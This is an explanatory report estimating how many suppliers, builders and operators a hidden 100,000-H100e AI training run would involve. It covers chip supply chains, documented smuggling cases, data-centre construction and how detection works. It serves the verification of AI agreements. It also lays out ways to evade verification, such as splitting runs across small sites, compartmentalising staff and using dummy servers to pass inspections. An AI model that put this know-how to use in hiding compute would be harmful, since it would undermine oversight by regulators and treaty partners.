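# How many people and organisations a secret frontier AI training run would need, and how that affects its chances of staying secret

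## What a secret training run is and what it needs

A covert training run is a large AI training run whose existence, scale, location or purpose its operators deliberately hide from a particular party, such as a regulator, a rival state or the public. Covert runs matter mostly because they could undermine proposed laws or treaties that limit AI development. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect the main threat to such agreements to come from well-resourced states. Any such run needs chips, a building with a large electricity supply, skilled staff, data and money. Other people supply most of these, and they can refuse to help or reveal the project. The chances of keeping the secret therefore depend partly on how many of these people there are and how many know what they are helping with.

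An AI model is a very long list of numbers, which are random at first. Training makes the model useful. Many chips work together to adjust the numbers over and over, so that the model predicts its training data a little better each time. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a simplified sequence: build a large computer, pretrain a model on a large body of unsorted data, then bring out its abilities with methods such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills that models learn through reinforcement learning.

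The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones on many tasks, so the threshold rises whenever someone builds a better model. This definition is based on ability, but the size of the training run is used as a proxy. Size is usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps the chips carry out during the run. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on AI models and hardware, finds that this total has grown about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020.

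The proxy is rough. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. That comparison covers only each model's final run, and GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are included. A project that had to work out its own methods in secret would need much more compute than its final run alone, while one that copied known methods might not.

Data and know-how are the easiest inputs to obtain secretly, because they can be copied without removing the original. Chips are the hardest. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that computing hardware suits verification because frontier AI requires it, large clusters are easy to notice, suppliers can withhold it, inspectors can count it, and few companies have enough of it. A training run also needs a site and a power supply, because the chips must be housed and cooled.

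### Secret from whom, and about what

The operator of a secret training run may want to hide that the run exists, how large it is, where it takes place, what it is for or what came out of it. The operator may want to hide any of this from the public, a regulator, a rival state, a treaty partner or its own staff, and the run can be well known to one of these groups but unknown to another.

Anthropic's dealings with outside evaluators are a mild example. METR, an organisation that assesses AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published with most of the evidence METR had found most informative redacted at Anthropic's request. Anthropic was worried that other developers might use the information to move faster. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI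 development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic concedes that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs, and it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that the exact compute behind most frontier models is often proprietary. Read strictly, the definition of a covert run includes a company that keeps this number from its competitors, which is ordinary commercial secrecy. Governments are troubled by runs hidden from someone with a right to know, such as a regulator with a reporting rule or a partner in a verification regime (the declarations, inspections, records and intelligence that parties use to check that everyone is keeping a rule on AI).

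A developer who needs to hide the size of a training run may also have to withhold the model, because releasing a strong model reveals something about how much compute was used to train it. When developers give too few details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from a model's benchmark scores. On models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI did not trust the method for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and an unusually efficient training recipe would also make the estimates less accurate.

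### Who can stop a project and who can expose it

A veto point is an actor whose refusal would stop the project. For example, a cloud company is a veto point if the developer has no other source of chips. An exposure point is an actor, record or physical trace through which outsiders could learn of the project. A power company's consumption records are an exposure point but not a veto point. A chokepoint is a stage of supply with very few suppliers and no ready substitute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the example of ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

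Counting every firm in the chip supply chain as a participant would be misleading, because most of the people counted could neither stop nor reveal the run. ASML, for example, could hold up the production of future chips, but it has no say over a run on chips already in a data centre and would probably never hear of one. The cloud company belongs in the count on both grounds, because it can refuse the job and can also report it.

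What participants know matters as well as their position. Participants are witting if they know what the project is for and unwitting if they don't. The engineer who restarts a crashed training job at night is very likely witting, but the electrician who wired the building may not be. Compartmentalisation, dividing work so that each person knows only the part they need, makes more of the participants unwitting. It does much less to reduce exposure points, because an electrician who doesn't know what the building is for can still mention it to a neighbour, and the project still generates invoices.

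The detection lag is the time from the start of a covert project until the party it is being hidden from discovers it. If a run lasts 90 days and an inspector learns of it on day 100, the operators already have their model.

### A reference project

Counting participants requires a project of definite size. Take 100,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), a quantity of computing hardware expressed as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance. At full speed each performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed, and that the run lasts 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds:

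100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The project's electricity use can be estimated with the factors Epoch AI used for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. An H100 draws at most 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.03 for the other hardware around the chip and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, then takes three quarters of the result because average draw is below the peak. This gives an average of about 1.28 kilowatts per chip and 128 megawatts (MW) for the whole project, with a peak near 170 MW. Other rules of thumb give similar figures. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100e with 10 MW, which would put the project at 100 MW. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of has 1.1 gigawatts of capacity for about 700,000 H100e, which scales to 157 MW. Roughly 130 MW is a fair middle figure.

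Renting chips for the run would cost far less than building a new site. At the $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour that Epoch AI assumes, the run's 216 million chip-hours would cost between $410 million and $475 million. The 700,000-H100e site cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100e. At that rate, a new site for the reference project would cost $5 billion, including chips.

The table compares the project with Epoch AI's estimates for known models. The last two columns give the hardware and average power needed to reach each total in 90 days under the assumptions above. They do not describe how the developers trained these models.

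| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100e for 90 days | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,800 | 9 MW |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 21,000 | 26 MW |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 48,000 | 62 MW |
| Reference project | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 128 MW |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 148,000 | 189 MW |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 161,000 | 206 MW |

These estimates vary in quality. Epoch AI labels the Claude figure speculative and warns that its Grok 4 numbers rest on often vague public statements from xAI. Grok 4 is closer to the reference project in chip-hours than its FLOP total implies. Epoch AI estimates that it used 246 million chip-hours, only 14% more than the reference project. Most of the difference between the FLOP and chip-hour comparisons comes from utilisation, since Epoch AI's figures imply that xAI's chips ran at about 56% of full speed.

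In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. That is odd, because training compute grows fivefold a year and Epoch AI had projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Either developers have made larger runs without publishing the figures, or they have found ways to improve their models with less compute. Anthropic gave part of the answer on 4 December 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them far less. The disclosure included no figure for any single model, and there seems to be no published estimate for other developers' closed 2026 models.

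Within a day, the disclosure had started an argument about covert projects. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN passes on a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and calls it really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply, is less alarmed. He notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more, and he thinks the implications depend on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. Nobody outside the companies can settle that, but the chance that those abilities may need less is serious enough to treat 100,000 H100e as the scale of the largest known runs and not as a minimum. A 10²⁶ FLOP run needs about 32,000 H100e and 41 MW under the same assumptions.

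An operator could also use fewer chips for longer. Half as many chips running for 180 days instead of 90 would do the same total computation on half the power, but this would double the time in which a leak or mistake could expose the run. Run length has an economic limit, which Epoch AI models as an opportunity cost. Hardware and algorithms keep improving during a run, so beyond a certain length it is better to wait and start later.

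### Three cases

The number of outsiders involved in the reference project depends on which inputs the actor already has and which it must acquire in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar division when they split the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: stopping the misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor, keeping new chips from going anywhere unmonitored, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Three example projects correspond roughly to these tasks.

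In the company case, a firm hides a run in computers it already uses. It already has the chips, building, staff and data. Capacity is no obstacle either. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, put the largest site's monthly capacity at more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4, and the reference project equals about 15 such runs. Outsiders have a fair idea of how much hardware such firms have, but cannot easily see how a firm uses it. Epoch AI began publishing hardware estimates for five leading developers with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Because the firm may not need to acquire anything new, secrecy depends on who inside the company, or at its cloud provider, would recognise the run.

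In the diverted-chips case, the buyer cannot get the hardware openly. Diversion means moving chips from their declared buyer or destination to an undeclared one. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. That is the same order of magnitude as the $5 billion for the whole reference project, although smuggled chips may well end up scattered among many buyers. The buyer may already have capable engineers and plenty of data, but it must acquire the chips in secret, through sellers and shippers. It has to gather enough of them in usable form before one of those people, or their paperwork, exposes it.

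In the state case, a government builds an undeclared site. It can provide land, electricity, money and staff on its own authority. Whether it already has the chips depends on the state. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A government with a large domestic stock could hold some of it back as undeclared compute, meaning AI chips that their holder has not reported to the body entitled to know about them. A government without such a stock has to divert chips first, so it faces the same problems as a buyer of diverted chips in addition to its own.

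Either way, somebody has to build a new site, or several. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with as few as 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, which is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Divided this way, the reference project would need 20 sites, each harder to notice but with its own builders, guards and power connection. It is unclear in this case whether a government's power to command all those people makes up for needing so many of them.

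## Chips: a few makers, many resellers

Of the three example projects, only the company starts with its chips already installed. A buyer of diverted chips needs a supplier, and so does a government without a large stock of its own. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations, though they warn that public documents omit private deals. Very few of these organisations could stop a secret training run by refusing to supply it, and most of those few are manufacturers that don't know where their products will end up.

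### From lithography machine to server rack

Chipmakers print an AI chip's circuits onto a silicon wafer, and the finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet machines from the Dutch company ASML. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for making the 3-nanometre generation of chips.

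AI chips need data quickly for their calculations, so they have stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply HBM. Joining the memory to the processor takes a specialised step called advanced packaging, and TSMC does about 90% of the kind that AI chips need, known as CoWoS.

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips and has TSMC make them. Its main rivals are AMD, Google, Amazon and, in China, Huawei. Epoch AI lists Broadcom as Google's design partner, and Marvell and Alchip among Amazon's. Server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Asus build the chips into servers and sell these to cloud companies and other buyers, sometimes through distributors. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which according to Epoch AI is often the server maker. The chips may still pass through several companies before they reach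 their users.

Some of these steps serve the AI industry almost exclusively. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. AI chips are therefore easier to track by counting HBM stacks or finished packages than by counting wafers, which would require separating the AI dies from everything else the same factories produce.

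### How concentrated each step is

The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. To calculate it, take each supplier's share of the market in per cent, square it, and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. The HBM market scores 4,174, which fits shares of 57%, 22% and 21%:

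57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would make a market equally concentrated, which is 2.4 for HBM. US agencies treat any market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu leaves out the squared market shares of suppliers too small for a source to list separately, so the true index values could be slightly higher.

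| Step | Main suppliers | Leading share | Index | Equivalent equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Chip design software | Three firms | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Leading-edge logic | TSMC | 92% (Taiwan) | none given | none given |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
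| AI chips | Nvidia | 86% | none given | none given |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |

Akimitsu labels the chip figures as 2025 market data, but some are older. The entries for ASML and for Taiwan's 92% cite a supply-chain study that Khan and colleagues published in 2021. The age doesn't matter for ASML, since Koopmanschap and Barten also describe it as the only maker. Taiwan's share is less certain. It is at least five years old, and it covers a country, while the other rows cover firms. The source of Nvidia's 86% is unclear, because Akimitsu credits Khan and colleagues in the text but analysts' estimates in the notes to the table. The exact number matters little here, since Nvidia alone would add 4,900 points to the index even at 70%.

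### Who can refuse a secret buyer

A dominant supplier can raise its prices or refuse to sell. Akimitsu explains why refusal is the greater threat for small but essential inputs. A rise in an input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If an input makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price makes the chip only 0.1% more expensive, but if nobody will sell the input, the chip can't be made. China, which produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, began requiring licences to export the metal in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

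Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could, in the worst case, halt all production of AI chips, because the world has only a handful of the necessary factories. They also think that nobody today could secretly build a new factory capable of making frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex.

TSMC could stop making chips for Nvidia, or for everyone, but it can't withhold only the batch that will end up in a hidden data centre, because nobody at TSMC knows which batch that is.

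Nvidia and the server makers are better placed to refuse a particular buyer, at least when they know who the buyer is. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a broker calling himself William who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those smuggled into China.

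Refusals matter much less further down the chain, where a buyer can try many resellers. If a project depends on a single supplier who refuses half of the time, it fails half of the time. If the buyer can go to any of ten resellers, each of whom independently refuses half of the time, all ten will refuse only about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰). The actual market has far more than ten. Epoch AI cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found more than 70 distributors of banned chips in China in 2024, and a *New York Times* investigation that found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, describes a search of three Chinese marketplaces that found 132 listings.

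Resellers are replaceable in this way only for modest orders. To estimate the size of the market, Epoch AI assumes that a typical vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. At the geometric mean of that range, about 1,600, an order of 100,000 H100s would take the entire annual sales of about 64 vendors. Epoch AI estimates that there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, so one buyer would need roughly the whole market, and each seller could expose the project. A buyer would need fewer of the newer chips, since each is equivalent to more than one H100, but a project of this size would probably still need larger suppliers.

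CNAS describes two possible smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy chips in fairly small quantities from resellers in third countries. In the second, smugglers run a real cloud company abroad as a front, buy in bulk from server makers or chip companies, and send some of the chips on to China. The second route involves fewer sellers, but it depends on a company that Nvidia and the server makers know by name and can inspect.

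### Chips smuggled to China

Most of what outsiders know about diverted chips comes from the enforcement of US export controls on China. The Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it also required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The *Financial Times*, as cited by Epoch AI, reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in the following three months. The US government lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. Nvidia has since received US licences to sell its H200 in China, though it had not begun shipping under them by the end of January 2026.

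These controls leave two large gaps. Reselling the banned chips is legal in China, and as of early 2026 Chinese companies could generally rent the same chips in foreign data centres without breaking US rules. Enforcement was also short of money. CNAS calculated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. At the time, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had about $55 million a year to enforce export controls.

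Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's, and more than six times the reference project's.

Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100e of chips allegedly smuggled to China. Epoch AI thinks the true total is almost certainly higher, since some smuggling escapes both journalists and the authorities. But it doesn't treat the figure as a minimum, because courts haven't tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China.

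To estimate the rest, Epoch AI works from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it takes the alleged cases, discounts them for errors and exaggeration, and scales up for undetected diversion. The least certain part of this estimate is the detection rate, which has a median of 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% for the rate, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%. If 80% of the alleged 282,000 H100e reached China, the total would be 282,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2.3 million at a rate of 10%. The full model also allows for uncertainty about individual cases, and gives a median of 530,000.

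On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an estimate for buyers who import chips without going through a vendor. This gives a median of 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the export side. Averaging narrows the interval, which is why the combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than either model's. This makes the estimate look more precise than it probably is, because both models rely on press reports and may count some of the same chips. Earlier estimates add little independent support. CNAS put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025, but the ChinaTalk figure and half of Epoch AI's both build on the CNAS model.

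The documented cases are also much more concentrated than the retail market. Two of them, involving customers of Super Micro and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, make up about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e in Epoch AI's list. Applying Akimitsu's index to the whole list gives a score of about 4,100, almost the same as for HBM. Some of this concentration may be a selection effect, as journalists and prosecutors are more likely to notice a billion-dollar operation than a shop with a few dozen chips. Still, it suggests that anyone seeking 100,000 H100e would depend on a few large intermediaries, each of which could block the purchase until the buyer set up a replacement.

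### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution so far shows how few people such an operation may need. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China from a US manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro. They are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom the indictment describes as a broker and "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, so the charges against them are unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant and denies knowing about the scheme.

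Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that many of them went on to China in unmarked boxes. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* mentions a second broker, who allegedly helped Sun prepare a warehouse for a Commerce Department inspection. The indictment also refers to a network of other brokers, without saying how many. The scheme would therefore have involved at least four people in central roles, these other brokers, and whoever at the Southeast Asian company knew where the servers were going. Many more people must have built, packed and shipped the servers, but they may not have known that anything was wrong.

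Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100e. Some of this may not have reached China, but even the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say were diverted in a few weeks of April and May 2025 would come to about 29,000 H100e.

It is unclear from news accounts of the case what first made investigators suspicious. BIS placed a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before the indictment, and by December 2025 a Commerce Department officer was asking to see the servers. To pass the inspection, the brokers had filled the warehouse with thousands of non-working dummies, but surveillance cameras recorded them doing it, which created more evidence.

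According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, about 29 months before the public learned of it. The authorities knew sooner, but in December 2025 they still believed the servers might be in storage, or were at least still checking. Anyone who received working servers in May 2025 would have had time for two 90-day training runs before that December inspection.

In a smaller case, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips through his company, Hao Global (KEDT, *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China*, 2025). The participants included Hsu, a supplier in North Carolina, a logistics company in Hong Kong, and other companies and individuals who helped send more than $50 million in wire transfers. Police also arrested two people with alleged ties to the logistics company. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips from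 this case that reached China. The reference project would need 56 operations of that size, whereas the Super Micro scheme allegedly moved more than enough servers with a handful of organisers. The number of participants therefore depends much more on the size of each channel than on the number of chips.

The Super Micro case is also one of the few that allegedly involve a major AI developer. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the servers went to a company in Thailand and then to Alibaba, which denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware. The article does not connect the servers to the training of any particular model.

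There is better evidence that Chinese developers have relied on foreign chips in general. CNAS looked at 22 notable models that were developed entirely in China and whose training hardware was public. Only two had been trained on Chinese chips. Developers could have bought the chips for the other 20 legally, either before the export controls or under exceptions to them, so this doesn't show that any of the models were trained on smuggled chips.

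### Known owners, unknown locations

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these, or 78%, to the company that owns them. The unit appears to be H100 equivalents, since Epoch AI elsewhere equates 660,000 H100 equivalents with about 3% of the world's stock. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners whom Epoch AI doesn't list individually, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million with no known owner.

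Epoch AI traced chips by dividing Nvidia's revenue among its largest customers, using analysts' estimates and companies' spending figures, rather than by following individual chips to individual buyers. It attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, for example. The errors in this method can easily be larger than the reference project, which is only 0.5% of the world total. Even for CoreWeave, a cloud company that publishes unusually detailed information about its hardware, Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 811,000 to 866,000 H100e, a range more than half the size of the reference project.

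A list of chip owners also doesn't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and most frontier developers rent. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even a complete list of owners would therefore be of little help in the company case, where the owner of the chips is known and the secret is what the chips are being used for.

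Much less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold about 15% of them, or 3 million. It only looked for large sites, so a more thorough search (the subject of the next section) would find more. About 12.7 million H100e have a known owner but are not in any building on Epoch AI's list.

The Megaspeed case shows that investigators can know chips are missing without knowing where they are. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at the company's sites. Investigators can question Megaspeed about the other 50,000, but the gap doesn't prove that any were diverted. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

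CNAS has proposed software that would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. This could show which chips had disappeared and which exporter had sold them, but not where the chips had gone. In June 2025 the idea was still a recommendation. CNAS suggested that BIS could use its existing licensing powers to require foreign owners to provide this proof at regular intervals, and to require notice whenever a controlled chip changed hands. A treaty might go further and require every chip to be registered.

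### When the chips are made in China

Domestic production reduces the number of foreign companies that could block the project. A Chinese buyer of Huawei's Ascend chips needs neither Nvidia nor a US export licence. Huawei designs the chips, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, may manufacture them. If the Chinese government is behind the project, it has authority over both companies and wants the project kept secret, so neither seems likely to refuse.

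Other foreign suppliers remain important for now. According to CNAS, both TSMC and SMIC made Ascend chips, and in June 2025 US authorities were investigating TSMC's role. If Akimitsu is right that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron hold the entire HBM market, then a Chinese chip that uses HBM needs memory from one of them, whether new, stockpiled or diverted. ASML can also still block access to the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. China's position would change a great deal if its own companies could replace these suppliers, even with inferior products. A state might accept slower chips and higher electricity use for a supply chain that foreigners could not interrupt.

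The domestic stock is already large compared with what a single training run needs. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers officially bought about 400,000 H100e from Nvidia between 2022 and 2025. That leaves roughly 700,000 of the 1.12 million attributed to China, most of which are probably Huawei chips. The total would cover seven reference projects of 100,000 H100e each, but the chips are divided among many owners, and CNAS describes the software for Chinese chips as less mature than Nvidia's, so gathering enough for one run would be harder than the total implies.

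Domestic production also makes the chips harder for outsiders to track. Nvidia's sales leave revenue reports and export records, and involve foreign distributors whom US prosecutors can charge. None of these helps much when a Chinese company sells to a Chinese buyer. Epoch AI can divide Nvidia's sales among named companies, with some error, but it has to assign all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a single group.

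## Building and powering a hidden data centre

In the company case, there is already a building to house the 100,000 H100e, but a buyer of diverted chips or a government with an undeclared stock has to find or build a site with about 130 MW of power and enough cooling. The best-documented comparison is the eight-building campus in Abilene, Texas, the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the total power of each building at about 147 MW, after comparing six sources that ranged from 139 to 190 MW. Epoch AI also estimates that the campus holds 1.019 million H100e, or about 127,000 per building, so one building would be enough for the reference project.

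### Who takes part

At least nine companies have had a named role at Abilene, not counting suppliers and subcontractors. According to Converge Digest, Crusoe develops the site in a joint venture with Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, on a campus run by Lancium. Construction Digest lists DPR Construction, Southland Industries and Rosendin as members of the building team. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. An earlier plan also involved Microsoft, which would have leased the site from Oracle for OpenAI's use, according to DatacenterDynamics.

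Construction crews are by far the largest group. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that Crusoe had more than 1,000 construction workers on site in January 2025, and Construction Owners later put the number at around 6,000. By June 2026, some 8,000 people had worked 20 million hours there, according to Oracle figures in Time (2026). Divided equally among the eight buildings, that is 2.5 million hours each. At that average, the first building, which took 69 weeks from land clearing to full operation, would have needed about 900 people working 40 hours a week. The total number of people involved would be higher, since many tradespeople are on site for only part of a project.

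Running the site takes far fewer people than building it. The local development corporation expected about 100 permanent jobs from the two-building first phase, so one building would need around 50. Microsoft employs 325 people across all its data centres in Texas, but a report quoted by Gizmodo estimated that building new ones would take 2,892 workers at the peak.

The table applies these figures to a single building. The last two columns are judgements about what each participant would need to know and whether it could stop the project.

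| Participant | Number or example | What they need to know | Veto point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Lancium | Someone wants a large site with power | Only if no other site will do |
| Permit office | Local authorities | Address, buildings, generators | Yes, unless the state overrules it |
| Power supplier | Grid and on-site gas at Abilene | Size of the load | Yes, unless there is another source |
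| Makers of transformers, generators and cooling plant | Several firms | Specifications and delivery address | Rarely |
| Main contractors | Three named firms | They are building a data centre | Replaceable, with delay |
| Construction crews | About 900 full-time equivalents | Their own part of the work | Not individually |
| Network carrier | One or two firms | Where to connect, and how much capacity | Rarely |
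| Site operators | About 50 | The building runs AI chips | Collectively |
| Developer and chip owner | Crusoe and its partners, Oracle | Who the customer is | Yes |
| User | OpenAI | What the chips are for | Yes |

Only the user of the chips has to know that they will train a frontier model. An electrician who wires the racks will probably realise that the building is a data centre, but from the outside, training a model looks much like using one to answer customers' questions. Secrecy is also normal enough in this industry to attract little attention. Time reports that non-disclosure agreements are common in construction and AI infrastructure, and Lockwood lists the Abilene development under the name "Project Ludicrous".

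How much workers' ignorance of the training run protects the operator depends on what the operator needs to hide. If an agreement requires every large AI data centre to be declared, an undeclared building is itself a violation, and a pipefitter who has never heard of a training run knows enough to expose it. People may also draw attention to a site for unrelated reasons. Workers at Abilene complained to Time about a lack of handwashing stations and about managers who called cold drinking water a "luxury".

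A government can give orders to the permit office and the power company, so neither can block the project, and their records are harder for outsiders to get. It still needs roughly as many builders as a private company would.

### What outsiders can see

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof. Epoch AI's analysts look for this equipment together with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses of the same size and shape rarely have all three.

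Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity used by the computers and network. The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. With the usual conversions (3 gallons per minute per cooling-tower ton and 4,396 watts per ton), that flow corresponds to a cooling capacity of 211.7 MW.

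Other estimates are less accurate. Epoch AI thinks its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. It once wrongly estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings are harder to assess because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack chips more densely.

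Thermal cameras can show whether the equipment is working. SynMax, a company that sells monitoring services, flew a drone over a 50 MW data-centre unit with a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling units on the roof were cold, so SynMax concluded that the data-centre unit was not yet running. A government hiding a site would refuse drones access to the airspace.

Electricity records can also help reveal a data centre, because its demand is high and nearly constant, whereas most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this pattern doesn't identify an AI site, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. Using the records also requires utilities to cooperate, and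 they may have little to report about a site that generates its own power. But on-site generation involves other people and organisations, such as turbine suppliers and whoever delivers the fuel.

The turbines can be conspicuous. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but in April 2025 photographs from a plane showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the case and notes that satellite images could also have revealed the extra turbines.

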